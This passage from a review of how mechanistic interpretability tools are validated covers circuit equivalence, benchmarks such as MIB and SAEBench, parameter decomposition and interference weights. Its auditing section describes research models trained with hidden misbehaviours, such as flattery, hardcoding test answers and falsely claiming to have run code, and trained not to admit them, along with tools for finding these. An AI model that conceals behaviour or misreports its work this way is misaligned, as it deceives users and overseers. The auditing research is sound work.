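Three tests suggested that the bands share one mechanism. Edges found only in one band's circuits also helped on the other bands. A core of edges shared by most bands achieved at least 99% of the full circuits' performance in every model larger than 70 million parameters. Moving internal activations from an input in one band to an input in another did not disrupt the computation. Repeated runs within a single band also gave circuits that differed in structure but worked equally well. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* calls the apparent difference between bands phantom specialisation, and attributes it to ACDC removing edges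 one at a time. When either of two edges would work, a tiny difference in the inputs can affect which one ACDC keeps.

This negative result is informative only if the tests could have found a real difference, so the experimenters trained small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue required the model to copy a token from the prompt, and the other required it to ignore the prompt and answer from memory. Direct ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the original tests correctly found two mechanisms in them. The tests could still miss very small effects in the copying task, and they did not examine token positions or the features inside a component. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave similar results.

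Evaluating the circuits with every edge leaving a selected component, rather than only the selected edges, raised their apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. It also hid the differences between circuits, because the extra edges filled any gaps in them.

### Every subcircuit of a tiny network

Researchers can test every possible circuit in a network with four hidden neurons, but they can only sample the possible circuits in a language model. "Which Circuit is it?", a series of posts by unruly abstractions, tests all the circuits in small networks trained on logic gates such as XOR. The series follows work by Méloux and colleagues, who found 85 perfect circuits in a slightly larger network, and examines whether further tests could narrow the choice down.

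The first network has two hidden layers of two neurons each. Several circuits, each a selection of these neurons, reproduced XOR perfectly on the four possible inputs, and many of them were not subsets of one another. Choosing the smallest did not identify a single circuit, because some had the same number of edges arranged differently. Adding random noise to the inputs made every circuit's output differ somewhat from the network's, but did not distinguish the best two circuits. Extreme inputs such as (0, 10), which the network was not trained on, did not distinguish them either.

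The full network's training affected these comparisons. The first network had learned from noisy inputs. A second learned from almost clean inputs, which left its behaviour away from the four corners nearly unconstrained. The leading circuits in the second network did differ, but one handled noise better while another did better on extreme inputs. Some circuits even outperformed the full network on noisy inputs. More tests had revealed more differences between the circuits without showing which one was right.

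The later posts examine the inside of the network. In *poking and editing the circuits*, interventions helped to distinguish the two leading candidates, though not conclusively. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* then treats the whole subcircuit as one component and the rest of the network as another, to see whether counterfactual tests give a more definite answer. The sequence suggests that comparing outputs alone is a poor way to choose between the candidates.

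Méloux and colleagues describe the problem as one of identifiability, a concept from statistics. An explanation is identifiable if enough evidence would leave only one candidate. A researcher who finds a circuit first and then interprets it might find several circuits, or several interpretations of one circuit. A researcher who proposes an algorithm first and then looks for it might find that several algorithms fit, or that one algorithm fits in several places. Méloux and colleagues found all four kinds of ambiguity in their experiments.

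These counterexamples do not prove that finding a unique explanation is impossible. Stricter criteria might still single one out, and Méloux and colleagues suggest combining several criteria. More data will help if circuits vary because the sample of inputs was small, but if they vary because the criteria allow many answers, more data will confirm all of those answers.

### Scoring equivalent circuits as one mechanism

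The results on copying suggest that if many circuits carry out the same computation, a benchmark could treat them as one answer and give full marks for any of them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes discovery algorithms as drawing samples from a class of equivalent subgraphs, and recommends running the algorithm several times and keeping the edges that most runs select. A reference could then consist of these edges and a set of transfer tests, and a tool would not lose marks for an unusual extra edge that did no harm.

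It is hard to decide which circuits count as equivalent. In the earlier example of a network that outputs A OR B, a benchmark that treated {A} and {B} as equivalent would accept either circuit, even though each omits a pathway. Wang and colleagues' completeness test detects the omission, because the network still works when A is removed, while the circuit {A} has nothing left.

The direction of the intervention also matters. In a network that computes A OR B, corrupting either one alone in a clean run leaves the output intact, so neither seems necessary. Restoring either one in a corrupted run brings the output back, so both appear to be causes. In a network that computes A AND B, corrupting either one breaks the output, but restoring only one does not bring it back. A sensible equivalence test would therefore use interventions in both directions.

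Haklay and colleagues tested whether two heads do the same job by exchanging their weights, which should hardly change the model's predictions if they do. For every pair of heads in a circuit, they exchanged the weights that determine where a head attends, and separately those that determine what it writes, then averaged the two changes in output. They scored each grouping of heads from −1 to 1, with higher scores when heads are more interchangeable within groups than between them. The published groups for IOI in GPT-2 Small scored 0.21, and random groups scored −0.28, so the published groups reflect real differences between heads but are far from fully separated. For a different circuit, in GPT-2 Medium, the human groups scored only 0.02.

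Some circuits may also differ because the model uses different mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites Franco and colleagues, who traced a separate circuit for each IOI sentence and found that the circuits fall into families. If the model handles some templates differently from others, a single equivalence class for "the IOI circuit" would be too coarse, and a tool that reported two mechanisms should be scored as correct. Equivalence has to be tested in each case, because the result for copying may not hold for IOI.

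### Scoring causal effects

Mueller and colleagues' Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) mostly avoids the question of which circuit is correct. It scores how a tool's answer affects the model's behaviour, so it needs no human list of heads. The four tasks are IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions, and science questions from the ARC collection. The five models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B, and the small network with a known IOI circuit mentioned earlier. Every task comes with fixed altered inputs for the interventions, which settles the choice of ablation in advance and makes the scores comparable.

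The first of its two tracks tests circuit discovery. A tool ranks the parts of the network, and the benchmark uses the ranking to build circuits of many sizes, from a tiny fraction of the network to all of it. It calculates a faithfulness ratio like F above for each size and combines the results, so a tool scores well if even its small circuits work. This avoids having to pick a single cutoff, which caused trouble for ACDC in the CircuitKIT comparison.

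MIB combines the ratios into two scores, because a researcher might want a circuit that performs the task well or one that behaves like the model. The score for task performance is the area under the curve of F against circuit size, where larger is better. The score for similarity to the model is the area between that curve and 1, where smaller is better. For example, the negative name movers work against the correct answer, so a circuit without them might reach an F of 1.2. This would improve the first score but worsen the second by as much as an F of 0.8 would.

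The second track tests whether a tool can find where a model stores a particular intermediate value. For instance, adding 17 and 25 involves carrying a 1, because 7 + 5 = 12. Suppose a tool identifies a direction as the one that holds the carry. The benchmark replaces the activation along that direction with its value from a sum that has no carry. If the tool's identification is correct, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of such replacements that have the predicted effect. This is a demanding test of features, because a feature passes only if it has the right causal role in the computation.

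Attribution methods and methods that learn a mask did best on the first track, and a version of EAP with integrated gradients had the best average. Distributed alignment search, which learns a direction from examples of the replacements it should support, did best on the second. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons, which is disappointing because autoencoders are meant to improve on neurons. The comparison with alignment search is somewhat uneven, though, because alignment search trains on the kind of intervention that the benchmark scores, while an autoencoder learns its dictionary without information about which value to find.

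Researchers can submit new methods to a public leaderboard for each MIB track, which scores them on a private test set. This guards against fitting a method to particular prompts, and a language model cannot have memorised the unpublished answers. The score itself still has limits. In the first track, the four ordinary language models have no reference circuit, so a circuit that omits a backup pathway can score as well as a complete one, just as the smaller IOI circuit came closer to the model than the published one did. Researchers can detect such an omission only in the fifth model, whose circuit is known by construction.

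## Whether success on a small reference predicts success on large models

Researchers test interpretability tools on networks whose workings are already known because they hope to use the tools on large models. A reference is therefore only useful if a tool's results on it predict its results on large models.

### The argument from the easy case

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept unrealistic data because a tool that fails under such favourable conditions is very unlikely to work on a language model. Passing is much weaker evidence that the tool will work on one. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to auditing, using 720 language models that they trained to follow hidden decision rules.

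Suppose that 20 of 100 new tools would work on a large model, and that 19 of those 20 pass a test on a small reference. Because the test is easy, 48 of the other 80 also pass. Only one of the 33 tools that fail would have worked on the large model, so rejecting all 33 loses only one useful tool. Of the 67 that pass, 19 would work, which is 28% and not much higher than the 20% among all 100 tools.

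Both conclusions depend on the test. Suppose it handicaps good tools, so that only 12 of the 20 pass, while 48 of the 80 bad ones do. Then 20% of the tools that pass would work, and so would 20% of those that fail, so the result doesn't help us distinguish good tools from bad ones. If 19 good tools pass but only 8 bad ones do, 70% of the tools that pass would work. A pass can be strong evidence if bad tools rarely pass.

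### When the small case is the harder one

Some existing references have difficulties that a language model may not have, such as the small gradients of strictly trained networks and the heavy overlap between five features in two dimensions. The models in *Pando* may also be unusually hard to interpret, because Zhong and colleagues tested existing autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, which may have no dictionary entries for a rule planted in the model afterwards.

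We learn more about a tool from its failure if another tool succeeds with the same information. For example, TopK succeeded on Korznikov and colleagues' crowded data, so the task was hard but possible. Gradient-based methods gave Zhong and colleagues some useful information about the planted rules, so the models contained a signal for other tools to find.

### Parameter decomposition beyond toy models

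APD and SPD first recovered known answers from toy models that take in a single list of numbers. Language models process sequences of tokens, and Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, had to change SPD to handle them. SPD predicted the importance of its pieces for each token separately. In their example, "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", it could therefore give both occurrences of "bank" the same score, though the second probably matters more for what follows "manager". Christensen and Smith let the predictors take the other tokens into account. The earlier toy models could not have exposed this problem because their inputs were not sequences.

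They tried the new version on a transformer with two attention layers, one head per layer and no MLP layers. The input is a string of random tokens with a special marker at a random position and again at the end. The network has to output the token that followed the first marker. The expected circuit has two steps. In the first layer, the token after the first marker attends to that marker and records that it follows a marker. In the second layer, the final marker attends to this token and copies it.

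SPD recovered both steps. It used one rank-1 piece for each of the four matrices that determine where the heads attend, and one for what the first head copies. It used 11 for what the second head copies, probably because the network has to distinguish 128 possible tokens.

The reference answer here is less certain than in the model of superposition, because it comes from an argument about the task. Christensen and Smith write that a network can only solve the task in these two steps, but the final marker could in principle look up the first marker's position in one layer and attend to the next position in the other. Ablating the position information of the token after the first marker reduced that token's attention to the marker from 1.0 to 0.09, which supports the expected circuit. Christensen and Smith acknowledge that ground truth is hard to establish even for toy transformers.

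Christensen and Smith also applied the method to GPT-2 Small, using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and one about Tiger Woods and golf. It found 96 active pieces. Three of them, all in the first MLP layer, were specific to the athletes' names, and suppressing them made the model much less likely to name the right sport. Using so little data caused a new problem, because most of the network's weights were irrelevant to the two sentences and the decomposition could use them to build a smaller circuit of its own. They countered this by replacing only a random subset of the layers at a time.

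In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed an entire small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Their version of the method, VPD, split 24 weight matrices into 38,912 rank-1 pieces, of which about 10,000 remained in use. The model needed an average of 205 of them per token.

The main change from SPD was to supplement random ablations with adversarial ones, chosen to do as much damage as possible. Another new loss penalises pieces that are active often. Rank-1 pieces are simple, but a theoretical toy model shows that one can combine several mechanisms. In that model, 64 small circuits share layers of 21 neurons, and only one circuit is active at a time. Groups of eight circuits use the same input or output neurons, so their weights add up to a rank-1 matrix, which the older losses give no reason to split. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of the same fault in some real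 decompositions, where a piece seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether its input was strongly positive or negative.

Researchers therefore got useful warnings about the method from toy models, as well as early successes. But the version that passed the first toy tests had to be changed before it worked on a language model, and some of the changes concerned things that those toys left out.

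### Checking a decomposition without the answer

Nobody knows the true mechanisms of the 67-million-parameter model, so Bushnaq and colleagues had to rely on indirect checks. They first ran the model using its pieces and measured how well it predicted new text. The last column of the table gives the point in training at which the original model predicted equally well.

| Pieces used | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
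|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important pieces in full, others in random amounts | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The gap between the losses is small, but it can represent a lot of lost ability because models improve slowly late in training. When the output of an earlier autoencoder with 16 million entries replaced the activations at a single layer of GPT-4, the model's loss rose to that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

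Even perfect reconstruction would not be enough to validate a decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a fake decomposition with a separate component for every input. Each component is chosen to give the right output for its input, and only that component is marked as important there. This reproduces the model on all the training data but is just a lookup table. It fails if researchers switch the supposedly unimportant components back on in arbitrary combinations, because they interfere with one another. VPD's adversarial ablations are meant to rule out decompositions like this.

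The real decomposition only partly passed this test. After 20 steps of searching for harmful ablations, the output differed from the original by 0.83, where 0 means identical. After 320 steps, the difference was 40.2. Ablating some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces therefore changes the output drastically.

It is unclear how much this matters. In another theoretical toy case, requiring strict robustness rules out a decomposition that Bushnaq and colleagues would intuitively accept, because the search can combine random interference from circuits not in use. They have no fully satisfying rule for how much robustness to require, but suggest considering which ablations someone would realistically perform.

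Some of the other checks were more encouraging. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original number, and the number in use, counted slightly differently, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. The number of pieces VPD uses therefore does not seem to depend much on the number available. By contrast, transcoders, which imitate an MLP layer with a long dictionary of features, used more entries whenever they had more. After the researchers discarded weak activations, a language model could also identify which of several texts did not activate a piece about as well as it could for standard transcoder features. This is weaker evidence, because Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators often found patterns even in texts that activated random directions.

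Using only an easy test can lead someone to accept a very incomplete explanation. In one case study, a model predicts a closing bracket after "< u , v". Bushnaq and colleagues found a graph of 14 pieces that made the right prediction with everything else ablated, but it failed completely under adversarial ablation, a harder test. A graph they found with adversarial ablation, for a slightly shorter version of the prompt, had 162 pieces.

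Bushnaq and colleagues treat pieces that pass such tests as strong candidates for a network's mechanisms, but add that this assumes such mechanisms exist outside toy models. The successes on toy models made VPD worth trying on a language model, but they don't show how many of its 10,000 pieces are right.

### Interference weights

In a second line of work, researchers described a problem using a toy model and then looked for it in a real transformer. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied the matrix WᵀW in the standard model of superposition, which gives the effective weight from every feature to every output. An ideal network would connect each feature only to itself, but in the pentagon, the overlaps between columns also connect unrelated features. These connections, called interference weights, would make a circuit hard to read even if someone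 had found all the right features.

The Anthropic researchers suggested several ways to identify interference weights. One is to ablate a weight and see whether the network's loss rises. If it doesn't, the weight is interference. Another is to retrain the model with a different random seed and compare the two copies. In a model with 100 features in 20 dimensions, the useful weights were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other.

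Most interference weights in this simple model were small, so deleting all small weights would remove most of them. To test a harder case, Olah and colleagues built a version with 128 features in 16 dimensions, in which each output depends on a mixture of inputs. There the useful and useless weights overlapped in size, so size alone could not separate them. They asked readers to treat these results as preliminary, but the patterns resembled ones that Anthropic had seen in a small language model in 2023.

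A year later, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026, Transformer Circuits Thread) found clear examples of such weights in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. When the model reads "ACETYLCHOLIN", it correctly predicts "E". But the largest direct weight from the last token, "IN", promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output, but other paths in the network usually outweigh it.

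Both ends of the connection are ordinary tokens, so the example does not depend on a learned dictionary. This makes it unusually good evidence that a phenomenon from a toy model also occurs in a real transformer. The warning about weight size also applied to the transformer, because useful and harmful weights occurred across the whole range of sizes.

The hoped-for remedy, removing the weights that matter least, carried over less well. Turner, Wu and Batson rewrote the network so that every token, position and learned feature had its own explicit connections, which turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million weights. They then ranked the weights by their estimated effect on the output. Removing the bottom 70% raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. But the remaining 15% is still about 50 million weights, 17 times the original network's parameter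 count.

A better ranking would probably not solve this. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, about 48% helped the model on average, although many of the effects were too small to be sure of. Turner, Wu and Batson suspect that the model needs a different set of features, in which fewer connections would be useful. The right features were known from the start in the toy model, but in the transformer a transcoder had to learn some of the features, and several of those it learned respond to more than one thing.

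### Judging tools by what people can do with them

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) argues for choosing problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measuring progress on practical stand-ins for them. It recommends that researchers try simple methods first, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and invent new ones only when those fail. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda emphasised choosing problems that people can already study on today's models.

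Testing a tool on a large model has advantages over testing it on a small reference. The large model includes all the complications that a toy model leaves out, so the results require less extrapolation. Nobody has to decide which of many equivalent circuits is correct. And even a tool that gives perfectly accurate explanations is of little practical use if asking the model a simple question would reveal the same thing.

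Sharkey and colleagues list several ways to validate an explanation, which can be roughly ranked by how demanding they are. A researcher can use the explanation to predict what a component will do on new inputs, or to predict unusual failures. They can replace part of the network with a hand-built version and see whether the network still works, or test the tool on a network where the correct explanation is already known. They can also use the explanation to achieve a practical goal. The most demanding test is to achieve that goal better than strong alternatives do, on tasks that nobody picked to suit the tool. Sharkey and colleagues warn that, without such comparisons, researchers may favour methods that work only in the best cases. They also worry that testing on small toy models could lead researchers to favour methods that fail in settings relevant to safety.

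Bushnaq and colleagues' edit of their language model shows why the last step matters. They changed one piece to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, and the edit worked. They compared it with a conventional method that trains a small adjustment to the same weight matrix. With 947 training examples, the conventional method had fewer side effects than the edit, both near the emoticons and elsewhere. With ten examples, it had fewer side effects near the emoticons but more elsewhere. They say they picked the task because the model had a few pieces devoted to emoticons. The edit achieved a practical goal, but it would not meet the most demanding standard.

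A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that people can rarely predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, citing Newton and Darwin. This is a fair defence of basic research, but it is less helpful to someone who has to decide which tool to trust now.

### Searching for planted behaviours

The most common practical test is to audit a model that someone has trained to misbehave. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 such models, all made from Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and was trained further to make it less likely to admit it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated the models. It could always chat with the model, usually had one extra tool, and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation.

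With chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another language model to write many pieces of text and had the target continue them outside the usual chat format, without looking inside the target. Tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. On models trained more strongly not to confess, these tools lowered the rate by almost four percentage points.

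Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall but clearly helped in one case, where a model was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an autoencoder, which pointed to features about AI governance. Two of the tools that only prompt the model succeeded in 15 of 16, which a comparison between the autoencoder and chat alone would have missed.

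Zhong and colleagues designed *Pando* to separate what a tool reveals from what the model's own output would reveal anyway. Each of their models makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, based on one to four of the ten pieces of information it receives. Some models also learned to give a correct explanation of their rule, some a false one, and the rest none. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with one tool's output, and had to predict the others.

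Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much a tool can help. If I is the amount of information that the tool's output adds about a new decision, beyond what the agent already has, the tool can increase the best possible accuracy by at most

√(I/2)

A tool that only repeats information the model would give if asked has I = 0 and cannot help. In the experiments, asking the truthful models directly worked at least as well as any interpretability tool. For the other models, gradient-based methods raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Autoencoders, circuit tracing and the logit lens gave no reliable benefit.

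### From planted behaviours to natural ones

A planted behaviour is also a kind of reference, so we can ask whether results from these tests carry over too. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for strange behaviour that nobody had planted. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a line of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". An agent then saw the original conversation and had to predict whether such a change would affect the behaviour.

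Karvonen and colleagues gave the agent three kinds of tool that had helped in earlier searches for planted behaviours. One was a sparse autoencoder, and the other two described activations in ordinary language. None improved on reading the conversation alone in either of the two target models. The result was the same for predictors from three companies.

This failure to carry over is worrying, but the tasks in the two tests also differ. In the earlier searches, the agent had to find out what the behaviour was, whereas here it could already see the behaviour and had to work out the cause. The tools' outputs usually contained references to both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a statement that one caused the other. Karvonen and colleagues also excluded tools that change activations, because an agent could have used them to run something close to the experiment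 it was supposed to predict.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a method that did carry over. The method trains a small fraction of a model's weights on examples of a suspected behaviour, which a model tends to learn faster if it already has that behaviour. This distinguished five models with planted behaviours from matching controls, which ten prompting methods had failed to do. The paper then tests the method on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. For this behaviour, training 5% of the available weights produced 64% of the effect of training all of them. For angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an extensive search had not found in this model, training 5% produced none of the effect.

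The method requires an auditor to suspect the right behaviour first, and the best fraction of weights varied between experiments. Kane and colleagues have also not compared it with alternatives in a realistic audit. In their work on AuditBench, they used the versions based on a smaller model, Qwen3 14B, and selected seven in which the planted behaviour was clear enough. Training a behaviour into a model does not guarantee a good test case, so the answers used in practical tests need checking too.

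### Useful tools and correct explanations

A tool can be useful without explaining anything correctly. The best tool in AuditBench doesn't explain how the model works. The autoencoder that helped with AI regulation mainly suggested a topic, which the agent then confirmed by asking questions. That suggestion would have been just as useful if the autoencoder's features were only loosely related to the model's own. Korznikov and colleagues' partly random dictionaries were also good enough for editing facts. A wrong explanation may not matter to someone who only wants to find a behaviour or change an answer, but it does matter to someone who wants to rely on the explanation in an untested situation.

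Practical tests also make failures hard to diagnose. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools often produced relevant evidence that did not help the agent. For a model that cheats at programming problems by hardcoding the answers to tests, the autoencoder's output included features about competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Agents also ignored some tools. In two thirds of the runs where they could have the target model continue plain text, they never did. A low success rate could therefore mean that the tool was wrong, its output was too noisy, or the agent used it badly.

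Zhong and colleagues could separate these explanations because they knew which pieces of information each rule used. This let them examine the tools' outputs directly, without the agent. The gradient scores tracked which pieces of information affected the decision. Most of the other outputs mainly reflected what the pieces of information were and their values, whether or not the rule used them, and a better agent would not have fixed that.

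## How tuning to one benchmark can mislead

Zhong and colleagues could explain why their tools failed because they knew the rules they had planted. But when people also use a reference computation to develop a tool, knowing the answer lets them keep adjusting the tool until it returns what they expect. Its score then partly measures how much they adjusted it, even if they acted in good faith.

### Settings chosen with the answer in hand

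Most tools have hyperparameters, which are settings the user chooses before running the tool. The main ones for a sparse autoencoder are the size of its dictionary and the number of entries active on each input. Korznikov and colleagues set both to match their synthetic data exactly. Nobody can do this for a language model, because nobody knows either number.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso avoid part of the problem by recommending a dictionary much smaller than the number of features and by reporting results for a range of active entries. But when they varied the overlap between features, they had to pick one number of active entries, and they chose 25 because it seemed to suit most designs on their data. On the same data, Chanin later found that F1, which measures whether entries are active at the right times, peaked at about 25 to 30 active entries for Matryoshka autoencoders and fell steadily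 for the other designs, while the match between learned and true directions (MCC) stayed level or rose. The best setting therefore depends on the score, and a developer needs the true features to compute either one.

Parameter decomposition has the same weakness. SPD split one matrix of the compressed computation model into about 50 pieces or about 100, depending on the strength of a penalty, so a developer who expected 100 could have chosen the penalty that produces 100. One check that takes little compute is to rerun a tool with settings that are wrong by a factor of two. If it then stops finding the right answer, its success on the reference is weak evidence that it will work on networks where nobody can choose the settings to match an expected answer.

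### Assumptions shared by the method and the benchmark

A developer can also build facts about the benchmark into the method. In SynthSAEBench, for example, many features form groups of four siblings, and only one sibling can be active at a time. An autoencoder that allowed only one active entry in each group of four would probably score better, but we have no reason to expect concepts in a language model to form groups of four.

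Results from Mueller and colleagues may contain a subtler case. They ran edge attribution patching (EAP) with three kinds of replacement value, then scored all the circuits using just one kind, values from an altered input. On GPT-2 Small, where a score of 0 means that the circuits behave just like the model, EAP scored 0.03 when it had also searched with values from an altered input, 0.29 with averages and 0.30 with optimised constants. On the network with a known circuit, where the score measures whether the edges are correct, values from an altered input did worst, with 0.73 compared with 0.78 for averages and 0.77 for optimised constants.

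Mueller and colleagues expected the first result because the search more closely resembled the evaluation. They also argue that altered inputs isolate the relevant distinction more precisely, which would be a real advantage. The two networks are very different, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap comes from the resemblance alone.

### The best of many noisy runs

Suppose a developer tries 20 equally good settings, and the score has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring setting will look about 1.87 × 0.02 = 0.037 better than it is.

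| Settings tried | Expected overestimate of the best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.023 |
| 20 | 0.037 |
| 100 | 0.050 |

If the developer compares this best result with a single run of an older method that is just as good, the new method will win 20 times out of 21. Rerunning the winning setting with fresh noise removes the overestimate.

Real settings usually differ in quality, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If true quality also varies between settings with a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest score among 20 settings will be about 0.053 above the average, but only half of that difference will reflect better quality.

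*CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia et al., 2026) gives an example of how a selected result can mislead. It compares fine-tuning only the 30% of a model's components that a circuit discovery method ranked highest (the circuit) with fine-tuning a random 30%. In the best case, fine-tuning the circuit raised accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions from 66.7% to 69.7%, but the average difference across all 16 combinations of method and model was −0.1 percentage points. The paper reports this as a null result. With 300 test questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so reporting only the best case would have presented noise as a finding.

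### An audit of SAEBench

The size of this problem depends on how noisy the scores are. SAEBench is the standard collection of scores for sparse autoencoders trained on language models, and in May 2026 Chanin audited the six evaluations in it that measure general quality. He set out five things that a good score should do:

- rise with the true quality of an autoencoder, wherever that is known
- increase as training proceeds
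- stay nearly the same when someone repeats the evaluation with another random seed
- differ between autoencoders by much more than it fluctuates within one training run
- rank autoencoders the same way when someone changes a setting that should not matter

Sparse probing checks whether a simple classifier can detect a concept, such as the language of a text, from only k dictionary entries. A newer version, sae-probes, uses 113 data sets instead of five. In automatic interpretation, one language model describes an entry and another uses the description to predict which texts activate the entry. RAVEL tests whether editing entries can change one fact about a city or other entity without changing other facts about it.

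The remaining two ablate N entries. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned to use an irrelevant clue, such as a person's gender when predicting their profession. SCR ablates the entries most associated with the clue and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) ablates the entries that matter most for detecting one profession and checks whether this harms detection of that profession more than of others.

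Chanin ran each evaluation five times on one published autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B. The table's last column gives the smallest difference between two autoencoders, each evaluated once, that would be reliable at the 95% level. This difference is about 3.9 times the standard deviation.

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
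| RAVEL, leaving other facts alone | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Automatic interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL, changing the target fact | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, N = 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, N = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP, N = 500 | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

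Noise of 0.02 is therefore realistic for several of these scores. For sae-probes, though, the best of 20 equally good settings would score only about 0.004 too high.

Chanin trained four very different autoencoders on 1.5 billion tokens each and measured how their scores changed during training. TPP rose with ten or fewer entries ablated, but fell for all four autoencoders with 50 or more. SCR fell for two of the four at its usual setting of ten entries, and generally fell for the other two at 50 or more. A developer who relied on these scores could conclude that training makes an autoencoder worse.

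Developers more often compare close variants of one design. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka autoencoder that differed in a single setting, with three seeds each, and calculated how much of the variation in each score came from the choice of version. Only seven of the 34 scores showed differences between versions that were clearly distinguishable from noise. Four of these measure basic properties such as reconstruction error. The other three are the sae-probes scores at two settings and the RAVEL score for leaving other facts unchanged.

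For nine of the 34 scores, each training seed produced a different winner. About 13 scores would show this pattern if winners were purely random, and Chanin does not treat it as separate evidence. The four versions may also have learned equally good features, in which case a score that failed to separate them was correct. Disagreement between the scores is a more serious problem. Their rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 for the four very different autoencoders but only 0.08 for the close variants. For the close variants, sparse probing with k = 1 and with k = 10 had a correlation of −0.4, although four autoencoders are too few to measure this precisely.

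Chanin tested whether the scores agree with the ground truth by training 35 autoencoders on SynthSAEBench and building artificial versions of the tasks. Automatic interpretation and RAVEL need real language, so he could not include them. The table shows how closely each score's ranking of the autoencoders matched the ranking by MCC.

| Score | k = 1 or N = 10 | k = 4 or N = 100 | k = 16 or N = 500 |
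|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| TPP | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, features too rare for the dictionary | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

The third row is a control. The autoencoders had no room for these rare features, so a good score should not depend on them, yet TPP tracked quality better on them than on the features the autoencoders were expected to learn. Even at its usual setting, where it looks acceptable, SCR ranked a perfect autoencoder, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Sparse probing was the best of the three, but it cannot separate good autoencoders from very good ones. With k = 16, nearly every trained autoencoder detected single features with over 99% accuracy, while MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

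Chanin advises against using SCR and TPP, and calls sae-probes the most reliable of the scores he tested. But sae-probes uses only which dictionary entries are active and how strongly, so it can't detect whether their directions are wrong. When Chanin shuffled the dictionary of a real autoencoder, giving each entry another entry's direction, the sae-probes score stayed at 0.881. The automatic interpretation score also stayed the same, at 0.790, while RAVEL fell from 0.697 to 0.290. A developer who tuned an autoencoder to sae-probes alone could end up with useless directions.

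The audit's check against the truth has a similar weakness, because it depends on one kind of synthetic data, which Chanin helped to design. When he repeated the check on three altered versions of the data, SCR's correlation with MCC at its usual setting ranged from −0.10 to 0.90, but sparse probing's ranged from 0 to 1. Neither range is very informative, because each version had only five trained autoencoders. The decline during training and the low ranking of the perfect autoencoder are stronger evidence against SCR.

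### Optimising the score itself

Some tools use the score as their training objective. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trained an agent to find circuits in GPT-2 Small by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The agent starts with 3,000 candidate edges, preselected by a version of EAP that uses integrated gradients (EAP-IG), and removes some at each step until it decides to stop. Its reward at each step is the change in

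Φ = w(1 − k/K) − λ max(0, τ − f)

Here k is the number of edges left, K is 3,000, f is the circuit's faithfulness and τ is the target faithfulness. The constants w and λ set the weight of each term, and λ is large, so the penalty for falling below the target is large. Above the target, extra faithfulness adds no reward, and the agent can increase its reward only by removing edges.

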